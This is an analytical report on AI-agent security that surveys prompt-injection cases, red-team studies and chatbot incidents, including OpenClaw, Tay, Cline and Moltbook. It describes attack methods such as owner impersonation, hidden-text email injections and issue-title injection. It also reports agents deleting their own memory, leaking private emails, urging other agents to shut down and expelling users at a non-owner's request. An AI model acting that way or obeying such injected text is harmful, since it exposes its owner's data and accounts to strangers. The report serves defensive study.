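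This advice would prevent the attack, but it is easy to violate by accident. Supabase designed its MCP server for building and testing prototypes. A developer may connect an assistant while the database holds only invented customers, then launch the app with the same database. Once real customers can write to the database, the connection is exposed, even though the developer has not changed the connection. In September 2025 Supabase announced plans for a "production mode" that would restrict risky behaviour in projects with real customer data. It described this as a project setting, so a developer working alone might still have to remember to turn it on.

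## What happens when a personal agent is opened to other people?

Most attacks through support queues and shared inboxes reached the assistant indirectly, in text that it read for an employee. People can also message a personal agent directly if its owner adds it to a family group chat or lets colleagues write to it on Slack. These people may all be friends, but when they ask the agent for something, it still has the access to files, email and a command line that its owner gave it for personal use.

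### OpenClaw's trust model in May and September 2026

OpenClaw runs through a gateway, a program that receives messages from chat apps, passes them to the model and runs the tools the model calls. In the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's security documentation, the developers assume that each gateway is one trusted operator's personal assistant. They warn that a shared gateway will not protect people who might attack each other, and advise giving such people separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally on separate machines.

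The May version already allowed a company to share an agent if everyone using it belonged to one trusted group, such as a team, and the agent was used only for business. The developers advised running a shared agent on a dedicated machine and keeping it out of personal accounts.

By September the developers had rewritten this guidance. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defines the supported scope as "a single operator or a mutually trusting team", and the project's overview page lists group chats and multi-user operation as supported within such a team.

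| | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | One person's assistant | One operator or a mutually trusting team |
| A company team | Acceptable under conditions | Part of the main use |
| People who might attack each other | Need separate gateways | Need separate gateways |
| Who can use the agent's tools | Anyone allowed to message it | Anyone allowed to message it |

The change is fairly small. A team that followed the May rules was still in scope in September, and a group of strangers was out of scope both times. The developers moved teams from an exception to the main rule around the time they added team features. According to SiliconANGLE, version 2.0 removed a limitation that had kept groups from working together with the same agent. The wording did not change everywhere at once. An August copy of OpenClaw's introductory page on GitHub still describes the program as "designed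 for a single operator".

Access to other people's conversations may have changed more. OpenClaw stores each conversation as a session and has tools that let an agent read sessions. According to a comment in the May documentation, an agent could by default read only the current session and any that it started. In September, an agent running outside a sandbox could by default read every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. But the May comment appears in an example for a sandboxed agent, and sandboxed agents still had the narrower limit in September, so the default for other agents may not have changed. Either way, the September defaults let a team member ask an agent outside a sandbox what a colleague discussed with it.

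### Why everyone shares the agent's access

Suppose Anna runs OpenClaw on her laptop and lets her housemate Ben message it. When Ben writes, the gateway checks that he is an approved sender, loads the right conversation and passes his message to the model. If the model calls a tool to open a file, the gateway opens it from Anna's account on the laptop. The operating system has no way to detect that the request came from Ben. The agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because Ben can use most of the access Anna gave it even though he has no account on the laptop.

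OpenClaw makes a few exceptions, such as barring people other than the owner from the tools that schedule jobs or change the gateway's settings. But by default, commands run without anyone's approval, and the sandbox is optional. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) found that the model alone determined which files to read or write. Its system instructions were to stay in its own folder unless the user asked otherwise, but nothing enforced them. If Ben asked for Anna's tax return, he would get it unless the model refused.

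The gateway uses a session label to choose which conversation history to load. The label does not limit Ben's access either. In the May version, all private messages went into one session by default, although the setup program chose separate sessions for new installations. With separate sessions, the model does not receive Anna's conversation when it answers Ben. But its tools can still open the same files, including the transcripts OpenClaw saves on the same machine, so Ben could ask an agent with full file access to open Anna's transcript.

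The team features in version 2.0 show who owns a session and who is watching it. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* describes them as usability features, not security boundaries. Reassigning a session to a colleague changes the displayed name and can change whose personal instructions the agent follows, even when it answers someone else. According to OpenClaw, reassignment doesn't grant or remove access.

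### The "Agents of Chaos" experiment

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when many people could message agents of this kind. In February 2026 the team ran six OpenClaw agents and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had an owner, an email account and its own virtual machine, and it talked to people on Discord, a group chat service. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two (Doug and Mira) ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The team did not restrict the agents' tools, so the agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions.

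In nine of the paper's eleven cases, someone other than the owner got an agent to do something the owner had not asked for, often without any technical skill. One researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to list files, run commands and transfer data, and they did most of it, although none of it was useful to their owner. Another researcher accused another agent, Ash, of a privacy breach, said that time was running out and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records with senders' addresses and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the messages themselves, Ash provided the text of nine unrelated emails.

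Jarvis, a personal agent, managed a mailbox in which researchers had planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. It refused when a researcher asked directly for the Social Security number. When the researcher asked it to forward the whole email, it disclosed everything, including the number. The researcher had no right to see the number or the email, so an ordinary access check would have blocked both requests. Jarvis had no such check, and its answer depended on whether the request sounded sensitive.

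Another researcher impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, by changing a Discord display name to "Chris". This failed in a channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, because Ash detected that the account's permanent user ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, and Ash accepted the name. At the researcher's request, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and it gave the researcher administrative access.

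A few lines of ordinary code could have compared the account's ID with the owner's in both channels. The system left this check to the model, which made it in one channel but not the other. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions as a partial fix. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same trick to make Ash email all its contacts a false accusation against a named person.

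In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, and Ash removed people from the server. Ash sent the constitution link to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

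The table below lists the other six cases. Nobody attacked the agents in the last two.

| Agents | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ash | A researcher asked it to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for that, so it proposed wiping its own email setup and did so once the researcher agreed. The email remained on the provider's server. |
| Ash | It had named six researchers in a public post. One of them complained and rejected each remedy it offered, until it agreed to leave the server. |
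| Ash and Flux | A researcher told them to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. |
| Doug and Mira | A researcher overloaded their owner's email server with about ten messages, each with a 10 MB attachment. |
| Quinn | The model provider's service cut off its answers on politically sensitive subjects. |
| Doug and Mira | Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. |

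### Requests that the agents refused

The paper also reports five attempts that did not go as the researchers expected. In one, an agent refused to spread instructions hidden in encoded text or an image, and it ignored fake administrator tags in more than 14 variations. An agent also refused to forge the sender's address on an email. Jarvis, which had already handed over the bank details, would not alter the account number in the stored messages.

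Most of these requests looked like attacks, but many of the successful ones looked like office work, such as listing recent emails or enforcing a server's rules. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models resisted familiar forms of injection far better than unfamiliar ones. It is a problem for a shared agent, because a dishonest coworker can ask for things that coworkers normally ask for.

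In another attempt, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly rejected the message. However, they checked the story by asking the supposedly stolen account, and a thief in control of it would also have claimed to be the owner. They also rejected the other kinds of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have regained their trust.

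In the fifth attempt, a researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although they ran on the same model and had the same owner. They later discussed the request on Discord, and Mira adopted Doug's more cautious policy. An owner who sees an agent refuse a stranger once can't count on it to refuse the next time. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded.

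### How far the results generalise

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and they give no failure rates. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and seven of the eleven cases involved Ash. The worst leaks and takeovers all involved agents running on Kimi K2.5. But the researchers did not test Kimi K2.5 and Claude with the same requests, so the results do not show that Claude was safer.

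The researchers also chose the agents' broad permissions. A more careful owner could have withheld command-line access, which would have prevented some of the damage, but probably not the email leaks, because the agents needed to read email to do their job. The software was also at an early stage. Scheduled jobs often failed to run, and the team installed a new version partway through the study.

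Later work gives success rates, but for a different kind of attacker. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can only plant text in places such as emails, web pages, files and skills, which are add-on instructions for an agent. The researchers used a model to generate attacks, kept 330, and ran them on seven agent systems with four leading models. The attacks succeeded more than half the time against most systems, and the systems that resisted them better were significantly less useful.

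These rates probably overstate the risk of a complete attack. Some of the 330 cases test whether planted text gets into an agent's memory or standing instructions. Others start with the text already there and test whether the agent acts on it. An outside attacker needs both steps to work. When Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw, that happened much less often than either step alone. Li and colleagues also used OpenClaw to screen the generated cases, which probably favoured attacks that work on it.

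On the other hand, the rates may understate what someone can do by messaging the agent directly. Li and colleagues excluded such attackers because they would have made the test too easy. They explain that when a user asks an agent to edit a configuration file, the request hardly looks harmful, and the agent tends not to block it. Anyone in a shared chat can make such a request. Neither study measured how often an agent obeys someone who is allowed to message it but should not have the owner's access.

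### Misuse or an invitation to share?

"Agents of Chaos" can be read as a study of OpenClaw used outside its intended scope. OpenClaw's developers had warned about sharing an agent before the experiment began. In January, the documentation for the project, then called Clawdbot, described how a friendly tester asked the agent on its first day to list the contents of its owner's home directory, and the agent posted the whole list to a group chat.

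The defaults also keep strangers out. OpenClaw answers an unknown sender's private message with a pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. According to the change log, the developers revised the setup notices to explain that OpenClaw is personal by default and that shared use requires extra protection. The May documentation includes sample settings for a public agent that has no access to files or the command line. The developers do not treat a report as a vulnerability if it depends on hostile users sharing a gateway. In their experience, most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

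On the other reading, people will naturally share an agent that lives in their chat apps. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than twenty channels that OpenClaw can join, including Slack and Microsoft Teams. Organisations have also adapted it for groups. The United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* describes turning the single-user agent into a platform for a whole organisation without changing its code.

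OpenClaw's own developers eventually began sharing it too. In their account of version 2.0, they say they wanted to work on tasks together and hand them over, but could not bring in a colleague without losing the context the agent had already built up. InfoQ (2026) quotes Steinberger, the project's creator, as saying that everyone on the team had moved to a shared agent that "knows what everyone's working on".

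The warnings were accurate, and an owner who ignores them is partly responsible for the result. But the second reading better predicts what owners will do. Approving a pairing code feels like agreeing to a chat, and owners can easily forget that the new person can now use the agent's tools. An owner who understands this still has to choose between giving a friend nearly all of the agent's access and setting up a second agent with less access.

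The September scope depends on team members trusting each other, and that trust can break down without any change to the gateway. A member may leave on bad terms, or someone may steal a member's Slack account. Even trustworthy members may paste in text from people who are not. A shared agent reads what every member gives it, so an email that one member forwards can lead it to misuse access that another member provided.

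## What goes wrong when a demo or internal tool is launched to the public?

Unlike the owner of a shared agent, a company that puts a chatbot on its public website can't list the people who use it. The launch also brings far more users, some of whom want a free language model, a laugh or something to steal. People in a pilot usually want the tool to work, so when it gives an odd answer, they rephrase the question or report the problem. A stranger looking for odd answers can keep trying for hours, then post a screenshot of the best one, which brings in more people to try the same trick.

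Even a tool that resists nearly every hostile request is at risk if people can retry without limit. Suppose one hostile request in 1,000 gets past a chatbot's rules and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. A pilot that includes 100 hostile requests has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. With 3,000 attempts, the chance is 95%. Real attempts are not independent, because people refine attempts that nearly worked and copy those that succeeded, so the success rate probably rises once somebody has found a way in.

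### Tay, the Chevrolet dealership and DPD

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the developers had built filters, stress-tested the bot and run user studies with varied groups. They also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot that about 40 million people used in China. Within a day, a group of Twitter users worked together to exploit a weakness in Tay and got it to post racist and other abusive messages.

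Microsoft took Tay offline. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized two days after the launch. Lee wrote that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, and that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. XiaoIce had a very large number of users, but Microsoft could learn little from them about the people who would attack Tay.

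The chatbot on a Chevrolet dealership's website in Watsonville, California, had also gone through a long trial with ordinary users. It came from Fullpath, which makes marketing software for car dealers, and ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that Fullpath had offered such chatbots for about six months and that several hundred dealers used them. Most shoppers asked about things like brake lights and service appointments.

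In December 2023, Chris White, a software engineer, was looking at cars online when he noticed that a site's chatbot was labeled "powered by ChatGPT." He asked it to write a computer program. It did, and his screenshots spread on social media. Other people then came to the site to see what else the chatbot would do. One of them, Chris Bakke, told it to end every answer by calling the answer a legally binding offer, and got it to accept $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe, which VentureBeat lists at $58,195. The agreement was not binding, according to Business Insider.

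Fullpath counted more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chatbot that weekend. In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, the company said the chatbot had "thwarted every attempt" and had never shared dealership data. The screenshots show that some attempts to make it misbehave succeeded, so the first claim is believable only if it refers to data. Still, Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused silly requests. Fullpath shut it down on the Watsonville site and released an update that bans users who behave this way. According to VentureBeat, people had played similar tricks at other dealerships, which began to disable their chatbots too.

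The delivery company DPD had used AI in its customer-service chat for years before its own incident in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, could not get the chatbot to put him through to a person. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that Beauchamp asked it for a joke, a poem about its failings and some swearing, and got all three. The chatbot also called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". His screenshots got more than a million views, according to The Independent's *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*.

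Beauchamp provoked the failure in about ten minutes, without any technical skill. DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the AI part of the chat, which seemed to be running again by the following Monday. The public had been using the service for years, but the software had changed, so the years without trouble were evidence only about earlier versions.

### Embarrassment and harm

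None of these incidents is known to have exposed private data or cost anyone money directly. Tay's messages offended people who read them, and all three companies got bad publicity and had to withdraw a product for a time. But the chatbots could do little except produce text. The one in Watsonville could agree to a price, though the dealer's staff presumably still had to complete the sale.

The same weakness is much more serious in a chatbot with access to accounts. A customer who can talk a bot into calling a $1 offer binding may also be able to talk it into issuing a refund, if it has a refund tool and nothing else checks the request. Public embarrassment is a poor guide to this risk, because a rude poem can get a million views while someone who finds a way to get other people's records has good reason to keep quiet.

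### Moltbook's open database

More recent launches have exposed data through mistakes in ordinary software that an AI wrote. In vibe coding, a person describes an application in everyday language and a coding agent builds it, often without anyone reading the code. The application doesn't have to contain a language model. While the builder is the only user, a missing access rule has no visible effect, because the builder is entitled to see everything. After launch, the missing rule lets strangers see everything too, although the application looks the same to the builder.

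Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, went viral in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that AI had written all the code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz describes how its researchers browsed the site like normal visitors and, within minutes, found a key to its database in the code the site sends to every visitor's browser.

Moltbook's database ran on Supabase, which designs the key to be public and relies on row-level security rules to determine what each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone with the key could read and change every table. The database held 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, tens of thousands of email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained keys for OpenAI's services, so the mistake also put accounts outside Moltbook at risk.

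Anyone could also edit posts on Moltbook. Thousands of agents read the site, so an attacker could have gone beyond vandalism and put instructions for them in a popular post. The agents' owners could have protected them only by keeping them off the site.

Wiz contacted the founder at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last of four rounds of fixes was in place at 01:00, a little over three hours later. After the first two rounds, the researchers could no longer access the sensitive tables they had reported, but they could still edit posts. After the third, they found other tables containing 29,631 more email addresses. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had examined exposed OpenClaw panels, found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media reported it first. Wiz does not describe any misuse by others, though it says the exposure raises questions about the integrity of everything posted and voted on during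 that time.

Moltbook's audience also differed from what the site implied. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. The site didn't limit how many agents one person could register or check whether a post came from an agent or from a person pretending to be one.

### How common are such flaws?

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications built almost entirely with the AI tools Claude Code and Lovable. Half of them went from the first saved change to the last in about eight days or less. About 11% were live on the internet, and the researchers audited a random sample of 200 live web applications. AI auditors listed suspected flaws, another agent tested them with harmless probes, and two of the researchers then checked each one that remained by hand.

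The researchers confirmed 1,186 flaws, and 182 of the 200 applications (91%) had at least one. They rated about two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical in severity. The most common was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they should not. It affected 64% of the applications.

Deng and colleagues also used the code, its comments and its history to try to determine how each flaw arose. They traced 174 flaws (15%) to designs meant for a demonstration. For example, one application protected login tokens with an encoding that anyone can reverse, and a comment in the code marked this as being for a demo. Another 50 flaws (4%) came from temporary code that nobody finished. One application had only a note in the code in place of a password check, so anyone who entered a registered email address was logged in as that user. These flaws were rarer but more dangerous, with 90%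 rated high or critical.

Together, these two causes account for about 19% of the flaws. More than half arose because the coding agent left out a protection that nobody had asked for, such as checking permissions on the server. Such omissions are less specific to prototypes, but a demo would not reveal them either, because the application works without the protection.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers took 70 of the flaws, restored each application to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked a coding agent to build the same feature again. They ran each version of the request three times per flaw, for 210 runs per row below.

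| Request to the coding agent | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
| The same, plus a request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| The same, plus a request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| The same, plus a set of security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| The same, plus a statement that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

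Telling the agent that the code should be ready for production, without describing a particular flaw, more than halved the rate. The phrase corrects the assumption that inputs can be trusted, since software in production has real users. The detailed requests did worst, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement about security. Switching from the mid-range model to the strongest one made almost no difference (26.2%). In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but still produced the insecure code, often with a warning or comment.

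Deng and colleagues did not audit comparable human-written applications, so their study does not show that AI writes less secure applications than people do. All 200 applications they audited were open source, so commercial products may differ. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that an application built this way is ready for the public just because it works.

Sometimes the builder never meant to launch the application. The security company RedAccess found about 380,000 public pages and applications made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that some of these tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. Axios confirmed several exposed applications, including one containing a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another containing a British cabinet supplier's unredacted customer-service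 conversations.

Axios says that about 5,000 of the 380,000 contained sensitive corporate data, while The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026) says that about 5,000 looked corporate and just over 2,000 of those, or about 0.5% of the 380,000, held sensitive data. Axios may have missed this distinction. Replit's chief executive replied that public applications are supposed to be reachable and that users can make them private with one click. Wix, which owns Base44, said that the owners of two of the reported applications had made them public on purpose, and complained that RedAccess had withheld the addresses Wix needed to check the rest. Both replies are reasonable about any single application, but neither helps an employee who did not know the setting existed.

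### Workplace agents without a login

Companies also give staff tools for building AI agents without writing code. Microsoft (2026) describes a typical mistake with one of these, its own Copilot Studio. Someone on a support team builds a help-desk agent and connects it to a company database. The builder turns off the login requirement, thinking that only colleagues will use the agent and that the data belongs to employees anyway. But an agent without a login will answer anyone who has the link, including people outside the company. Microsoft says builders also turn off the login for testing and forget to restore it, or think it is optional.

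A second setting can make this much worse by letting an agent use its tools through the builder's account instead of the account of the person asking. This is convenient during development, when the builder is the person asking. After publication, the agent becomes another confused deputy, because it acts with the builder's permissions for every user, including strangers if there is no login.

Nobody has published a precise count of such agents. *Agentic Recon*, from the security company Zenity, reports finding tens of thousands of Copilot Studio agents from the outside, but many required a login. It puts the number that were public and open to exploration in the "thousands". *Total Recon*, a summary of a talk by two Zenity researchers (Efrat and Ben Chaim, 2026), also gives thousands without authentication, but across several companies' platforms. Some of these agents are surely meant for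 the public, such as those that answer customers' questions, but others clearly are not, since one gave the researchers a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company.

Copilot Studio agents used to be public by default. According to Zenity, Microsoft made a login the default after Zenity's researchers presented the problem at a security conference in 2024. Builders who turn the login off now get a warning while designing the agent and another when publishing it, and administrators can block agents that don't require a login. The warnings help builders who have forgotten the setting but will do less for those who have decided that their agent is internal, so the administrator's block is the stronger protection.

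### What can a limited beta reveal?

In a staged release, the operator opens a system to a small group first and to everyone later. This limits the damage from early failures and makes it easier to withdraw the system. It can also reveal how people will abuse the system, but only if someone in the small group tries to. Fullpath, for example, learned more about abuse from one weekend of pranks than from six months at several hundred dealerships.

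A small hostile group can find many weaknesses, as the twenty researchers in the "Agents of Chaos" experiment did. Shapira and colleagues point out that a single concrete example is often enough to prove that a weakness exists. At Moltbook, even one outsider looking for mistakes before launch would have found the open database within minutes.

A beta can also attract hostile or curious users the operator didn't plan for. In February 2023, a *New York Times* columnist who was beta testing Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it could behave like a moody teenager called Sydney. Microsoft and the newspaper's readers both learned of the problem before the general launch.

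A beta gives much weaker evidence that a system is safe. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 3,000 attempts after launch would produce about 30 successes. This calculation also assumes that later attackers resemble the testers. But invited testers have given their names, have nothing to gain from theft, and may not think to register thousands of accounts or coordinate as Tay's attackers did. The result also applies only to the version they tested, as DPD's update showed.

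An operator can get better evidence by opening a system to strangers before connecting it to anything valuable. A chatbot that can only answer general questions will still attract people who enjoy breaking things, and their successes will do little harm. However, those people will mostly look for something funny to post. If the operator later adds customer accounts or a refund tool, the bot will attract people who want money, and the operator will have learned little from the earlier attempts about what these new attackers can achieve.

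## How often do attackers exploit these systems?

No organisation publishes a reliable count of attacks on AI systems, and the published cases are of three kinds. In a demonstration, researchers attack a system to show that the attack works. In an attempt in the wild, somebody attacks a real target, successfully or not. In a case of confirmed harm, there is a real victim and evidence connecting the loss to the attack. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, similarly separates "realized harm" from "demonstrated capability". It lists EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, although a paper about the flaw has "real-world" in its title.

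For *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues used AI agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, and counted an incident only if an agent's use of a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. That left 199 incidents.

| Kind of evidence | Incidents |
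|---|---|
| Demonstrations by researchers | 89 |
| Evaluations by AI vendors | 28 |
| Attack campaigns | 10 |
| Real harm, with an attacker | 10 |
| Real harm, no attacker (accidents) | 62 |

Prompt injection accounted for two of the ten cases with both an attacker and real harm. Excluding accidents, such as a coding agent deleting a live database, 117 of the remaining 137 incidents (85%) came from demonstrations or vendors' evaluations.

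Researchers have good reasons to publish attacks. A striking one brings them recognition, and many researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. Attackers would rather keep a working method to themselves. Vendors also tend to fix a flaw before the researcher describes it, so many published attacks no longer work by the time they appear.

A demonstration proves that an attack is possible in the set-up the researchers chose, but not that anyone else has tried it. The large share of demonstrations doesn't rule out criminal use, though, because a list compiled from public reports might miss attacks that criminals kept secret.

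### The Cline compromise of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding tool that had passed five million installs by early 2026. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort issues filed on the project's public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The software copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands, edit files and browse the web.

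*Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, reports that instructions in a title could make the agent download and run a stranger's program. This worked in every test on a copy of the project. The maintainers had limited the agent's credentials, so the only secret it could leak directly was the key to an Anthropic account. But the agent shared a store of saved files with the project's other automated jobs, including one that published a new version of Cline every night. An intruder could replace files in the store and wait for the nightly job to load them. That job's publishing credentials also worked for Cline's main releases. As in the Jeep, a part that faced outsiders could change what a more trusted part ran.

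The researcher reported the flaw on 1 January, followed up three times without a substantive answer, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day and replaced its credentials, but somebody had probably already got in. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly job had failed in a way the researcher recognised as the mark of a tool they had written and released for tampering with such stores. On 10 February an anonymous emailer claimed to hold working credentials. Cline replied that it had revoked them all, but it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program, and left the stolen one active.

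An unknown person used that token on 17 February to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only change was an extra step that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine, according to the project's advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026). The maintainers released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

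StepSecurity, a company that monitors software packages, reports about 4,000 downloads of the altered version. Nobody has published the number of people affected, but it is probably lower, because automated build systems also download packages and one person may install a program several times. The advisory rates the severity as low and says that OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Users were lucky that the attacker chose to install it, because the same token would have let the attacker publish malware.

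The unauthorised release is a confirmed but mild harm, and prompt injection probably played a part in it. The researcher calls the issue-sorting agent "the most obvious path" for the intruder but could not establish that the intruder took it. The advisory mentions a compromised token but not an AI agent, so anyone searching official advisories for attacks on AI would miss the case.

### Attempts by email

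On 22 October 2026 Sublime Security, a company that sells email protection, observed an invoice fraud that also targeted AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign in detail, and Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's report on it. The emails went mainly to financial controllers. They contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company, along with a made-up earlier exchange and a message supposedly from the recipient's own chief executive or co-founder. They also offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

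Each email also contained an instruction in characters that mail programs do not display. The instruction was for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email, with its PDF, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the recipient's own company. A forwarded invoice might enter the payment queue looking as if the controller had already seen it. The attacker was not trying to steal data, and a rule against sending mail to outsiders would not have stopped the attack, because the message would have stayed inside the company.

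Nobody has reported an agent obeying the hidden message or a company paying as a result. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some never showed the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and others identified the injection and recommended reporting it. None of the results Trent describes involved a model forwarding the email. The campaign is therefore a real-world attempt, and a fairly modest one, since the visible fraud could still work on a person if the hidden part failed.

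Five months earlier, two Sublime researchers, Bertiger and Wescott, had described attacks on agents that manage mailboxes as mostly "proof of concept". They said the kind of prompt injection that makes headlines was less than 1%, apparently of all the injection they see, but gave no totals. Far more often, they found hidden text meant to make an AI security filter let a fraudulent email through. One scam contained part of an Adidas newsletter, and another a passage from a romance novel. Neither text gives the model an instruction, so neither is prompt injection under the usual definition. In June, their colleagues Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (2026) that attempts to fool security tools made up almost all the prompt injection they had been seeing.

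Attacks on AI agents also share techniques with ordinary phishing, which makes automated counts unreliable. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used the same type of invisible characters as the invoice fraud, but only to break up words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them. Counting every email with such characters as an attack on an AI agent would greatly inflate the total. Still, there have been other campaigns like the invoice fraud. In October, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

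### Injection text on the web

Prompt injections are easier to count on public web pages than in private email. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, using an October 2025 copy of the public web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across just 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million addresses searched.

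The sites' own operators wrote 80.6% of these injections. Many seem to have wanted to keep AI systems away from their content, detect automated visitors or improve their own reputation. The most common template told the model to return random numbers. Another 17.6% came from people who supplied content to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% (220 injections) came from users' comments and posts. Few of the people who wrote these injections appear to have been trying to steal anything, though text that an operator plants on its own site can still harm a visitor's agent.

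The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. The success rate was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. The trials tested only summarising, so they do not measure what an agent with tools would do.

Google searched monthly snapshots from the same public archive, each with two to three billion pages. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions telling AI systems to go away, along with a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands that would delete a visitor's files. It saw little sign of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts,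 so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Both searches started from known phrases and would probably miss an attack in ordinary wording, such as the EchoLeak email. The archive also leaves out private mail, support tickets and most social media. For an attacker who wants one company's records, a single email to the right inbox might be enough, without putting text on thousands of public pages. The measurements are good evidence that crude injection is rare on the public web, but they don't show how often attackers target a particular company's agents.

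There is even less evidence that web injection has caused actual losses. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler and mentions financial losses, but its summary is AI-generated and the losses remain unconfirmed.

### Have the warnings been exaggerated?

Researchers have warned about prompt injection since 2022, but reports of actual harm are still rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported in May that there were only a handful of confirmed victims, and Darktrace sells security products, so it has little reason to play down the threat. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) likewise contrasts an extensive academic literature with relatively few documented incidents. Wang and colleagues collected every incident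 they could find and verify, and their collection contains 62 accidents that caused real harm but only two harmful prompt injections.

There are at least two explanations for the low count. Bertiger and Wescott suggest that developers know about prompt injection and defend against it, which pushes attackers towards other methods. If so, the count could stay low. Google says attackers weigh the effort against the likely reward. Prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and even a hijacked AI system often could not carry out a malicious action reliably. If this explanation is right, attacks will increase as agents improve. Google's explanation fits the earlier cases better. Researchers kept finding ways past the defences of large vendors such as Microsoft and Salesforce, so strong protection is unlikely to be the main reason there are so few victims.

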